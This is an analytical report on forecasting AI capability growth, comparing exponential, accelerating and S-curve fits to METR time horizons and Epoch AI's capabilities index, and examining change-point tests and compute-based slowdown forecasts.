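This table uses the logarithms of METR's horizons, so a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means it grows much faster than that.

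Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways. The first included only models that set a record on release. The second included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two were daily series built from the records. One used the best score so far, and the other interpolated linearly between records, which keeps a burst of releases from looking like faster progress. If one record was 140 on 1 January and the next was 144 on 1 May, the value for 1 March would be 140 in the first daily series and about 142 in the second.

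Epoch AI compared the curves using the expanding-window test, starting with at least four or five data points per curve. The first training period ended in January 2024 for METR's horizons, in June 2024 for the ECI, in September 2024 for mathematics and in January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI measured errors for the next observation and for periods of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, with six months chosen in advance as the main test. To check how stable each ranking was, it repeated the comparison after dropping single releases, or a tenth of the days at a time. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best.

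Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 compared with a single straight line. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The reasoning line started higher and was two to three times as steep. On each measure, however, several other accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

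WeirdML was the exception, where a single straight line predicted best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so the analysis could easily have missed a change in trend. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

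This is good evidence that the growth rate was not constant over the whole period, but weaker evidence that growth keeps accelerating. The best-fitting curve consists of two straight lines on a log scale, so the doubling time of METR's horizons would have fallen once and then stayed constant. Dating such a break and judging how certain it is are separate problems.

The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight. The test kept later data out of each fit, but Epoch AI chose its list of curves in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had arrived and done well. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have proposed the split, since OpenAI released its first reasoning model that September. METR's horizons provide only about two years of test data, or roughly four non-overlapping six-month periods.

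### The case for faster growth

The AI Futures Project, the best-known advocate of faster growth, does not rely mainly on curve fits. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. The accompanying forecast gave roughly equal weight to an exponential trend in horizons and a trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

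*Jacob Hilton's Shortform* argued that METR's measurements justify putting little weight on a faster-than-exponential fit, and mentioned 5% as a guide. One of the project's forecasters replied on its behalf and mostly agreed about the data, at least for growth that does not depend on AI automating research. The project included the faster curve because it considers faster-than-exponential growth plausible on conceptual grounds.

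One of those reasons is that long tasks may need few skills beyond those needed for shorter ones. A reader commenting on *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* describes a project of months or years as a loop: divide the work into parts, attempt one, and then move on, try again or revise the plan. A system that can plan, choose promising directions and recover from failure well enough for a week's work might need few additional skills for a year's work. *AI 2027* guessed that going from one week to one year is about half as hard as going from one hour to one week, although each step is five or six doublings.

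A toy model shows how this could produce a hyperbola. Suppose an AI makes one potentially fatal mistake per 10 hours of human work on average, but notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes. Its 50% horizon is then

10 × ln 2 / (1 − c) hours.

The horizon is 14 hours if the AI repairs half of its mistakes, 69 hours if it repairs 90% and 693 hours if it repairs 99%. If the share repaired rises by the same number of percentage points each year, the horizon follows a hyperbola and becomes infinite when the share reaches 100%. If the share approaches 100% but never reaches it, the horizon grows very long but stays finite.

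The other argument is that people can work on projects of any length, so an AI that matched them at every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. METR accepts there is a "good argument" for this, but says there is little data on how much faster growth would become.

METR's definition of the horizon complicates this argument. The people METR timed had a 50% horizon of only 98 minutes by METR's curve, compared with 137 minutes for GPT-5. METR says many of these people's failures had little to do with the difficulty of the task, so 98 minutes is probably too low. But if capable people succeed less often on longer tasks, an AI that exactly matched them would have a finite horizon.

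For this reason, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. For GPT-5, that was about four and a half hours. People were more reliable on longer tasks because their success rate falls more slowly with task length. Once a model is better than people on short tasks and its success rate falls no faster than theirs, the two curves never cross and the horizon is infinite.

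The author compared an exponential with a hyperbola by AIC and converted the results to Akaike weights, which are proportional to e^(−AIC/2) and sum to 1. For METR's 50% horizon, the weights were 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbola. For the human-relative horizon, they were 0.01 for the exponential and 0.99 for the hyperbola. These results exclude GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the author warns that they are sensitive to which models are included.

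The new measure is also extremely sensitive to the human data. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 440 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released days later, one of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. These figures rely on METR's human curve, which implies that people succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks. Assuming instead that well-motivated people would succeed on 50% reduces the horizons to 39 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 36 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The measure shows how steady progress can lead to an infinite horizon, but the human data are too weak to estimate when that would happen.

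### Objections to the accelerating curve

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that any AI is a finite system, so its time horizon may reach 1,000 or 10,000 years but will never be infinite. The project conceded that exponential trends are generally much more common, but defended a faster curve for METR's trend. For forecasts of the next few years, whether the horizon ends up infinite or just enormous matters little compared with when the curve's bend becomes noticeable.

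In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model. Much of it concerned the rule that each doubling takes 10% less time. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the horizon after t months is

H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α)).

The horizon becomes infinite at t = T/α, where T is the first doubling time and α is the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last. With the model's central values of 4.5 months and 10%, this happens after 45 months. The date doesn't depend on the starting horizon H₀, so even an AI that could only manage tasks of a nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon within four years. The original model fixed α at 10%, with no uncertainty, but at 5% the date would be 90 months away.

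titotal fitted such a curve to METR's data on 11 models, alongside another accelerating curve with the same number of parameters, to show how little the data constrained it. The two fitted the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The simulation also assumed that AI would speed up research, whichever curve it used, so even its "exponential" option grew faster than exponentially.

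The AI Futures Project agreed that its choice of curve was fairly arbitrary and corrected several mistakes. By then it had already added uncertainty about the 10% figure. It kept the conceptual argument, which it considers strongest for very long tasks. The argument is hard to test because METR's tasks in 2025 and early 2026 were all shorter than 30 hours.

Early measurements fell below the most sharply accelerating curve. After METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, *tdko's Shortform* compared it with an accelerating line from *AI 2027* that reached four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, measured at 42 minutes that November, was two and a half doublings short of four hours. However, titotal had already found that the published line was only an illustration and did not come from the project's simulations. The shortfall is strong evidence against that line but very little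 evidence against milder faster-than-exponential growth.

### The verdict depends on the vertical scale

Steady progress in log-odds looks like a slowdown in percentages and like exponential growth in odds. For example, yearly scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% rise by fewer percentage points each year, but their log-odds rise steadily, from about 0 to 1, 2 and 3. The corresponding odds are about 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20, so they grow by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

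An analyst can make any rising series look straight, or curve either way, by changing the scale of the vertical axis. A claim that growth is exponential therefore means little unless equal steps on the scale represent equal amounts of something that matters. METR measures the time horizon in hours of human work, which have a practical meaning because employers pay for human time. Progress that looks exponential in those hours looks linear on the ECI, which rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the horizon.

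Measuring capability in hours also has a weakness, because a model's horizon depends on how quickly tasks become harder as they get longer. Suppose models gain the same amount of ability each year, enough to double the horizon three times. If each doubling beyond one week required half as much ability, the horizon would double every 4 months until it reached a week and every 2 months after that. METR's chart would show an acceleration even though ability grew at a constant rate.

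This is essentially the argument that a year's work needs few skills that a week's work does not. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly linear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time should continue for longer tasks. It could become flatter, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, or steeper. If longer projects demand much more ability, for example because they require deep knowledge of one organisation, horizons would grow more slowly even if ability rose steadily.

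Their estimates also affect the curvature of the existing record. Allowing for the flat stretch substantially changed the horizons for six models in the range of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. These models are near the middle of the record, and estimated curvature depends on how the middle compares with the ends. At the recent end, most corrections METR has examined would lower the horizons and make the trend less curved.

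Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting the estimated abilities themselves when the conversion to hours is in doubt. Across METR's tasks, these abilities were almost perfectly proportional to the logarithms of METR's published horizons after rescaling (R² = 0.996). So far, a straight line on METR's chart has therefore also meant steady growth in ability, as measured by the log-odds of success. That agreement could fail to hold for much longer tasks.

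### Weighting curves that fit equally well

A forecaster who can't choose between curves can weight each one and combine their forecasts. Each weight should be proportional to the product of how plausible the curve seemed before seeing the data and how well it predicted the data. When the curves predict about equally well, as in Moss's analysis, the weights depend mostly on prior judgment.

The example below uses Moss's forecasts for a 125-year horizon and treats the intervals as roughly normal. The first forecaster takes the conceptual arguments seriously and gives the two accelerating curves a combined probability of 40%, while the second follows Hilton's guide and gives them 5%. Both give the S-curve 10%.

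| Curve | Chance of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 | First forecaster's weight | Second forecaster's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | under 1% | 50% | 85% |
| Quadratic | 85% | 20% | 2.5% |
| Power law | 70% | 20% | 2.5% |
| S-curve | about 0% | 10% | 10% |
| **Combined chance** | | **31%** | **4%** |

The first forecaster's combined chance is 0.2 × 85% + 0.2 × 70%, or 31%. Almost all of the difference between 31% and 4% comes from the weights, so forecasters should publish their weights with the result.

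Averaging probabilities is better than averaging dates. The first forecaster's average date, leaving out the S-curve, is mid-2031. That is unusually early for the straight line and late for the quadratic, and it omits the 10% chance that the horizon never reaches the target.

New data should change the weights slowly. Suppose a forecaster gives the straight line and the quadratic equal weight. Over the next year, the line predicts three doublings and the quadratic predicts four, each with a typical error of one doubling. If the horizon then doubles four times, that result is e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely under the quadratic as under the line, so the quadratic's weight rises from 50% to 62%.

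## Can a plateau be seen before it arrives?

Growth in AI capability must level off eventually, because no process grows forever. But an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential until it nears its midpoint. Early data provide a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about the ceiling, so forecasting a plateau requires evidence beyond the curve so far.

### How an S-curve departs from an exponential

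If E is the exponential that a logistic curve follows at first and L is its ceiling, the height of the curve is

y = E / (1 + E/L).

While E is small compared with L, the two are nearly equal. The gap between them grows slowly, as the table shows for an exponential that doubles every 131 days, METR's current figure:

| E as a share of the ceiling | Shortfall of the curve below E | Time to the midpoint |
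|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9% | 14 months |
| 1/4 | 20% | 9 months |
| 1/2 | 33% | 4 months |
| 1 | 50% | 0 |

METR's estimates for individual models can be wrong by a factor of two, so even the shortfall at the midpoint is within one model's margin of error.

Using many models helps less than one might expect, because nobody knows E in advance. Suppose E doubles every four months, and 12 evenly spaced releases over two years follow the S-curve perfectly, with the last one at the midpoint. A straight line fitted to their logarithms gives a doubling time of 4.7 months. The line is off by 0.12 doublings on average and never by more than about 0.25. If models also scatter around the curve by half a doubling, the bend is practically invisible. Two years after the last release, the straight line would be too high by a factor of 21.

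### How much of the curve is enough?

Rearranging the formula gives the ceiling:

1/L = 1/y − 1/E.

When y is close to E, this subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in y becomes a large error in L. The next table assumes that an analyst somehow knows E exactly and measures y once.

| Error in the measurement | Estimated ceiling, measuring at 10% of the true ceiling | Estimated ceiling, measuring at the midpoint |
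|---|---|---|
| 10% too low | 0.47 times the true one | 0.82 times |
| 10% too high | 11 times | 1.22 times |
| Half the true value | 0.09 times | 0.33 times |
| Twice the true value | no finite ceiling | no finite ceiling |

Simulations give a similar answer. Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to artificial data. When the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling was within 20% of the true value with 90% confidence. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, put the confidence at 95%. METR's horizons are much less accurate than this, so the result can't support a ceiling fitted to them, even after the midpoint.

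The results are much worse when the data cover less of the curve. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region for the ceiling when simulated data stop around the middle of the curve. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, mentions the stricter view that no estimate of a ceiling is trustworthy before the midpoint.

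All of this assumes that growth is logistic. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) constructs an S-curve that is a pure exponential up to half its ceiling and then starts to slow. Curves of this type with different ceilings are identical at first, so nobody could tell them apart from early data, even if the data were unlimited and perfectly accurate. Real processes can behave similarly. The first people to adopt a technology may differ from everyone else, in which case their behaviour is weak evidence of when adoption will slow.

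Fitted S-curves are also biased towards an early plateau. Modis found that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as the data allow, and he compensates by running several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to a simulated epidemic as cases came in. Until the true midpoint arrived, the estimated midpoint tended to stay close to the date of the forecast, so the epidemic usually seemed about to slow down.

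The same thing has happened with real forecasts. Sandberg and colleagues describe decades of predictions that world oil production was about to peak, made with plentiful data and a sound reason to expect a limit. They also cite a peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 that COVID-19 infections worldwide would total 14.12 million. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high.

### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

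*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. The paper fits a logistic curve to the 50% horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint falls on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint appeared. METR had reported that its own logistic fit put the midpoint far in the future. METR considers such fits unreliable because small differences in early data can lead to very different ceilings.

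A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. According to tdko, METR's time horizons were 92 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released that July. Interpolating between them puts this curve at about 103 minutes at its midpoint in early June, so its ceiling would be about 3.4 hours.

METR had already published a horizon longer than the 3.4-hour ceiling. On 19 December 2025 it added Claude Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes, though this estimate was too imprecise to rule out the ceiling. Ge and colleagues' data stopped at the model before Opus 4.5. On 20 February 2026, 11 days after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. After METR corrected its software in March, its estimate for that model was about 12 hours, with an interval starting at 5.3 hours.

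The 12-hour figure comes from Time Horizon 1.1, which gave recent models longer horizons. The largest increase for any model METR re-estimated was 55%, and raising the ceiling by that much brings it to 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval. Only METR's most severe correction, which cuts Opus 4.6 to 5 hours 20 minutes, would bring the model close to the ceiling. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview and, on the same day, the warning about measurements above 16 hours, which suggests that the newer model had a longer horizon still.

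### Why the curve fitted so well

Ge and colleagues compared curves by their mean squared error on the models used for fitting. The square root of that figure gives a typical error in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
| Two S-curves, for base and reasoning abilities | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 |
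| Two exponentials | 2,875 | 54 |

The single S-curve had an advantage because Ge and colleagues chose its parameters to minimise this error. It also has three parameters, while METR's exponential has two and minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon instead. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They also acknowledge that they didn't test any of the curves on new data, which they attribute to the small number of models.

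Measuring errors in minutes also gives the older models almost no influence on the fit. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts the horizon of o1, released in December 2024, at 39 minutes. A logistic curve through that point, with the same midpoint and ceiling, doubles every 87 days at first. In March 2023, when the original GPT-4 was released, the curve is at 19 seconds. METR's original estimate for GPT-4 was 5.4 minutes, so the curve is too low by a factor of 17 but by only five minutes. The good fit therefore mostly describes the models released from late 2024 onwards, whose horizons rose in a nearly straight line in minutes.

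### Does growth depend on new breakthroughs?

Ge and colleagues' main argument rests on a second model, which multiplies two abilities together:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning).

"Base" stands for what a model can do without extended reasoning, and the reasoning term applies only to models trained to reason. Each ability follows its own S-curve, and the γs are fitted constants. The estimated midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base ability was already levelling off when reasoning models arrived and kept the overall trend going. Progress will stop once reasoning levels off too, unless another breakthrough of similar size follows.

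To support this, Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially at first, continues to rise between the first and last midpoints, and then levels off. But in that theorem all the components grow from the start, so growth is fastest at the beginning and slows each time one of them levels off. METR's horizons instead grew faster once reasoning models appeared. The fitted model can reproduce this speed-up only because its reasoning component enters late.

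The trend in this model has six parameters and is fitted to 15 systems. The reasoning curve is fitted to six or seven of those systems, all released before its estimated midpoint, where data constrain a ceiling least.

The two-part model is also harder to test than the single S-curve, because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. Extending GPT-5's horizon to that date at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months gives about 6.7 hours from the original estimate of 137 minutes, or 10.4 hours from the revised estimate of 214 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had passed both figures by February, though its interval includes them. The two-part model's forecast and METR's exponential were therefore probably both too low before they began to diverge.

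The evidence since July is thinner. Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update, which used longer tasks, on 20 November, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. That counts against a general plateau in mid-2026. But with a doubling time of 131 days, the horizon would double only about once in the 140 days from July to that update, and the error in a single model's horizon is at least that large. The change of tasks makes a short pause even harder to see.

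Ge and colleagues leave open whether to expect another breakthrough. They accept that METR's trend makes sense if breakthroughs keep coming as often as in the past decade, and object only that nothing guarantees they will. Modis gives a reason to count on more breakthroughs. In his view, a trend already includes the kinds of events that occurred while it formed. For example, if competitors regularly launched powerful new products during that period, another launch is no reason to change the forecast.

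The strength of that argument depends on what counts as a breakthrough. If reasoning was the only one in seven years, and breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of another within two years is 25%. If there were seven smaller ones in that time, the chance is 86%. We can't tell which count is right from a curve fitted to 15 horizons.

Later in 2026, Ge and colleagues' work appeared as a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, under the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still says the aim is to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and now also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The argument that these forecasts are fragile is sound, but it applies at least as much to the fitted plateau.

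### How long should an unexplained trend last?

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that exponentials eventually become S-curves, but not necessarily when someone happens to be analysing them. It compares Ge and colleagues' forecast with United Nations projections that falling birth rates would soon level off, and with annual forecasts that solar power installations would stop accelerating. In both cases, forecasters repeatedly predicted a bend while the trend continued. The essay uses these forecasts because they failed, so they don't show how often predicted plateaus are wrong. The bias that Sandberg and colleagues found is better evidence.

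For a trend that nobody understands, the essay recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a process will continue for about as long as it has lasted already. Suppose we come across the trend at a random point in its life. If its age is a, the chance that it lasts at least another s years is

a / (a + s).

This equals one half when s = a, so the median remaining life is the trend's current age. The essay dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The trend therefore has even odds of lasting at least another seven years and a 2/9, or 22%, chance of ending within two.

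The rule is very imprecise. For a seven-year-old trend, the central 95% range for the remaining life runs from about two months to 273 years. The essay also calls the expected remaining life an average, but under this formula the average is infinite. With a distribution of the same type whose average remaining life is seven years, the median falls to 2.9 years and the chance that the trend ends within two years rises to 40%.

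The starting date matters just as much, and the rule doesn't specify how to choose it. If the relevant trend is the faster growth since 2023, it was about three years old in 2026 and had a 40% chance of ending within two years. If it began with the first reasoning models in September 2024, the chance was about 50%.

People also do not look at trends at random moments. METR's chart drew attention because time horizons had been growing quickly for years, and a trend that had stopped early would have attracted fewer forecasts. It is hard to say how this shifts the odds, but the assumption behind the formula no longer holds.

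The rule also does not account for how large the quantity would become. At one doubling every 131 days, another seven years would multiply horizons by about 740,000, turning 16 hours into nearly 6,000 years of full-time work. The rule counts any change in the trend as an "ending", including an acceleration, so the 22% is not the probability of a plateau.

The essay presents the rule only as a default for cases of true ignorance, and recommends forecasting from an understanding of the process when possible. Its example is the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and stopped at about 3,500 km/h. An engineer could have worked out the limit of the last engine type, and an economist could have judged that no country would pay for a successor.

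### Forecasting a slowdown from its causes

The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power. A company's spending plans extend several years ahead, so a slowdown could show up in them before it appears in test scores. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) links such plans to METR's time horizons in three steps.

1. A model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.
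2. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, so algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. As ideas get harder to find, steady progress requires steadily growing compute.
3. From 2019 to 2025, horizons and total research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. The model can match this only if a given percentage increase in training compute always produces the same percentage increase in the horizon.

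It follows that

growth rate of horizons = c × growth rate of research compute,

where c is a constant estimated from past data. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves. Horizons level off completely only if compute stops growing.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the third step on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose with compute in nearly straight lines with similar slopes. Ten times as much training compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, partly because the largest Llama models had too little training data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families of open-weight models and most of the horizons are estimates from other benchmarks.

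The forecast uses OpenAI's spending from 2018 to 2025 and the company's projections to 2030. Few companies disclose enough for this, and converting dollars into compute took some guesswork about chips, prices and how fully the chips were used. On these projections, compute keeps growing at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability is delayed from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80% reliability is delayed by seven years.

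A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the growth needed to reach them happens at the slower rate. Suppose horizons double three times a year for two years, and then the growth rate halves. A milestone six doublings away arrives on time. One nine doublings away takes four years instead of three, and one 15 doublings away takes eight instead of five.

The delays also grow if extra compute brings diminishing returns, as the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data suggests it does. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for this, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

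Faster growth has already weakened the forecast for the one-month horizon. The constant growth rate in the third step is a doubling about every seven months. If horizons instead double every 131 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they reach a working month of about 166 hours in June 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. Starting from METR's lower estimate of about 7 hours moves the date only to September.

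The model doesn't readily explain that acceleration either. The acceleration would require faster growth in research compute or a larger gain from each increase. Another possible cause is the compute that models use while answering. Reasoning models use a lot of it, and Whitfill and colleagues leave it out of their totals.

Whitfill and colleagues' most important assumption is that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. Human labour changes the result little. If OpenAI kept hiring at its past rate while compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. AI labour could matter far more, because it could speed up research without a matching increase in compute. Whitfill and colleagues leave that possibility out of their model, which they say holds only until such a process takes off.

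In its original paper, METR expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat and extra investment in algorithms to offset part of the slowdown. It also predicted that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. Horizons were approaching that range by May 2026, and in November METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical pace. If AI assistance caused much of that speed-up, a forecast based only on compute will predict a slowdown too early.

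## How is a change of pace detected, and did one occur in 2024?

A change-point is a date at which the level or slope of a trend changes. Analysts look for one by fitting a line that may bend once and checking whether the bend improves the fit by more than chance would. On the ECI, the frontier's pace appears to have nearly doubled in spring 2024, and METR's time horizons also began growing faster around that year. The evidence for a speedup is fairly good, but the start date is uncertain by more than a year, and the new pace could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one.

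### Fitting two joined lines

Piecewise regression describes a trend that bends once:

y = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − τ),

where τ is the date of the bend. Before τ the last term is zero and the slope is b. After τ the slope is b + d. The two lines meet at τ, so the level does not jump.

Finding the best bend takes four steps:

1. Pick a candidate date for τ.
2. Fit a, b and d by least squares and add up the squared errors.
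3. Repeat this for many other dates, leaving out those near either end of the record, where one of the lines would rest on only a few points.
4. Keep the date with the smallest total.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applied this method to 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a record on the ECI. The program tried 5,000 dates and chose 8 April 2024. Repeating the calculation for a few other dates shows how much the choice matters:

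| Date of the bend | Points a year before | Points a year after | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bend | 10.9 | 10.9 | 237 |
| 1 July 2023 | 7.1 | 13.5 | 190 |
| 1 January 2024 | 7.7 | 14.9 | 151 |
| 8 April 2024 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 138 |
| 1 July 2024 | 8.7 | 16.2 | 146 |
| 12 September 2024 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 159 |

The best-fitting bend reduces the squared error by 42% and makes the later slope 1.85 times the earlier one. Bends placed several months from that date fit almost as well.

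### Why ordinary significance tests fail

Epoch AI could have judged the improvement with a standard F test if it had named 8 April 2024 in advance. The F statistic, which compares the error that the bend removes with the error that remains, is 10.0. For a date fixed in advance, a straight trend would produce a value that high only 0.7% of the time. But the program chose the date that gave the largest improvement, and a search over many dates is more likely to find such a bend by chance.

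Robert Davies analysed this problem in 1977 and 1987. If the trend is straight, the date of the bend has no true value to estimate, so the usual theory does not apply. In 1993 Donald Andrews published critical values for the sup-F test, which compares the largest F statistic over all candidate dates with the largest that a search would typically find if there were no break.

Andrews's critical values assume a long series and variables without a trend, so they don't suit a short AI record well. Simulation works better. The analyst generates thousands of straight trends with the real release dates and random scatter, runs the whole breakpoint search on each, and counts how often the largest F statistic exceeds the one from the real data.

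An approximation similar to Davies's gives roughly the same result as such a simulation. If errors are independent, accounting for the search over Epoch AI's 17 dates raises the 5% significance threshold from 4.6 to about 9.4, and the probability of a result as strong as the real one from 0.7% to about 4%. An analyst who searched for the best date but used the ordinary threshold would wrongly find a break in about 20% of straight trends.

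Epoch AI used AIC and BIC instead, and counted the date of the bend as an extra parameter. Adding the bend lowered AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI converts the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which would raise even odds of a bend to 85%. But these criteria don't fully correct for the search over dates. By the same approximation, which assumes independent errors, adding a bend would lower BIC for about 15% of straight trends with these dates, and AIC for nearly 30%.

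Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from the 17 records. A trend with a bend scored better on AIC in 90% of them and on BIC in about 80%, so the result does not depend on one or two models. These percentages are not the probability that the bend is real, because samples from data that bend by chance will usually bend too.

The comparison also covered only one alternative, a straight line. A curve that steepens gradually would also fit the data better than a straight line, and Epoch AI later compared eight curves and could not rule out several that steepen gradually.

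### How well do the data fix the date?

To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI resampled the models and repeated the whole search. The 90% intervals were wide:

| Quantity | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 6 | 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 13 | 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

A blogger who repeatedly dropped a random fifth of METR's frontier models got a similar range of break dates. The bent line usually had a better BIC than the straight line. 90% of the break dates fell between the start of 2023 and May 2024, and half fell between late February and early May 2024.

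The date is uncertain partly because so few records were set before 2024. Between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, only GPT-4 raised the ECI frontier. GPT-4 was also unusually strong for its time, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.8 points higher almost a year later. METR's first set of tasks shows a similar pause. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and no model in Epoch AI's copy of the data exceeded 8.6 minutes until June 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration may therefore be other models catching up with GPT-4.

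The size of the break depends heavily on the oldest models. The intervals for the four records before GPT-4 extend 14 to 22 points below the central scores. If all four models really scored 8 points lower, the slopes before and after April 2024 would be 11.9 and 15.1 points a year, and the ratio would fall from 1.85 to about 1.3. Epoch AI reports that its conclusions hold without the models from before 2023. But without them, the period before the break is mostly the pause after GPT-4, which makes the earlier pace look especially slow.

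### A jump or a steeper slope?

Two joined lines can't represent a sudden jump, such as a new training method that raises the scores of all later models by the same amount. A jump requires a different term:

y = a + b × t + c × J,

where J is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards. The distinction matters for forecasts. After a jump of 5 points, the frontier stays 5 points higher than it would have been. If the slope instead rises by 7 points a year, the frontier is 7 points higher after one year and 35 points higher after five.

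OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. That is a natural date to test, and it doesn't come from a search through the scores. Fitting the same 17 records in four ways gives:

| Curve | Sum of squared errors | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 237 | 50.4 |
| Bend in April 2024 | 138 | 47.0 |
| Jump of 7.1 points in September 2024, same slope throughout | 161 | 46.7 |
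| Jump of 4.7 points and a steeper slope in September 2024 | 133 | 46.3 |

The last two rows do not count the date as a fitted parameter. The three curves with a change have almost the same BIC, so this comparison alone can't show whether progress jumped or sped up.

The records after September 2024 are more informative. They lie close to a straight line fitted only to them, which rises by 13.5 points a year with a standard error of 1.2. The curve with a jump but no change in slope rises by 8.8 points a year, almost four standard errors less, so a jump alone is unlikely.

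Data from another six months support this. Epoch AI's September 2026 comparison gave slopes of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. In September 2024, the line for reasoning models began at 137.3 points, while the line for other models stood at 132.6. By June 2026, the reasoning line was about 18 points above an extension of the non-reasoning line. The initial jump of 4.7 points accounts for roughly a quarter of that gap and the steeper slope for the rest.

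These two lines also show how a change in September could look like a bend in April. If we extend the reasoning line backwards, it crosses the other line in early February 2024. A method that forces the lines to meet will tend to place the bend earlier than the jump actually happened.

Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates the index. Its *Our latest work* lists a report from 4 November 2026 that introduces a Bayesian model. The new scores could shift these slopes somewhat.

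### The evidence from METR's horizons

METR noted a possible speed-up in its first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025). The paper reported that o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the long-run trend, but that the gap was "difficult to distinguish from noise". Exploratory work gave a doubling time of about six months for models from 2023 and 2024, and about three months for models from 2024 alone. METR concluded that neither was a sound basis for extrapolation. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, an essay from early 2026, notes that only six data points supported the early estimate of a faster trend.

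A later version of METR's paper added o3, which lay above the long-run trend with a p-value of 0.006. This is stronger evidence of a change, but it comes from a single model, and a one-time jump could have put o3 as far above the trend as a steeper slope could.

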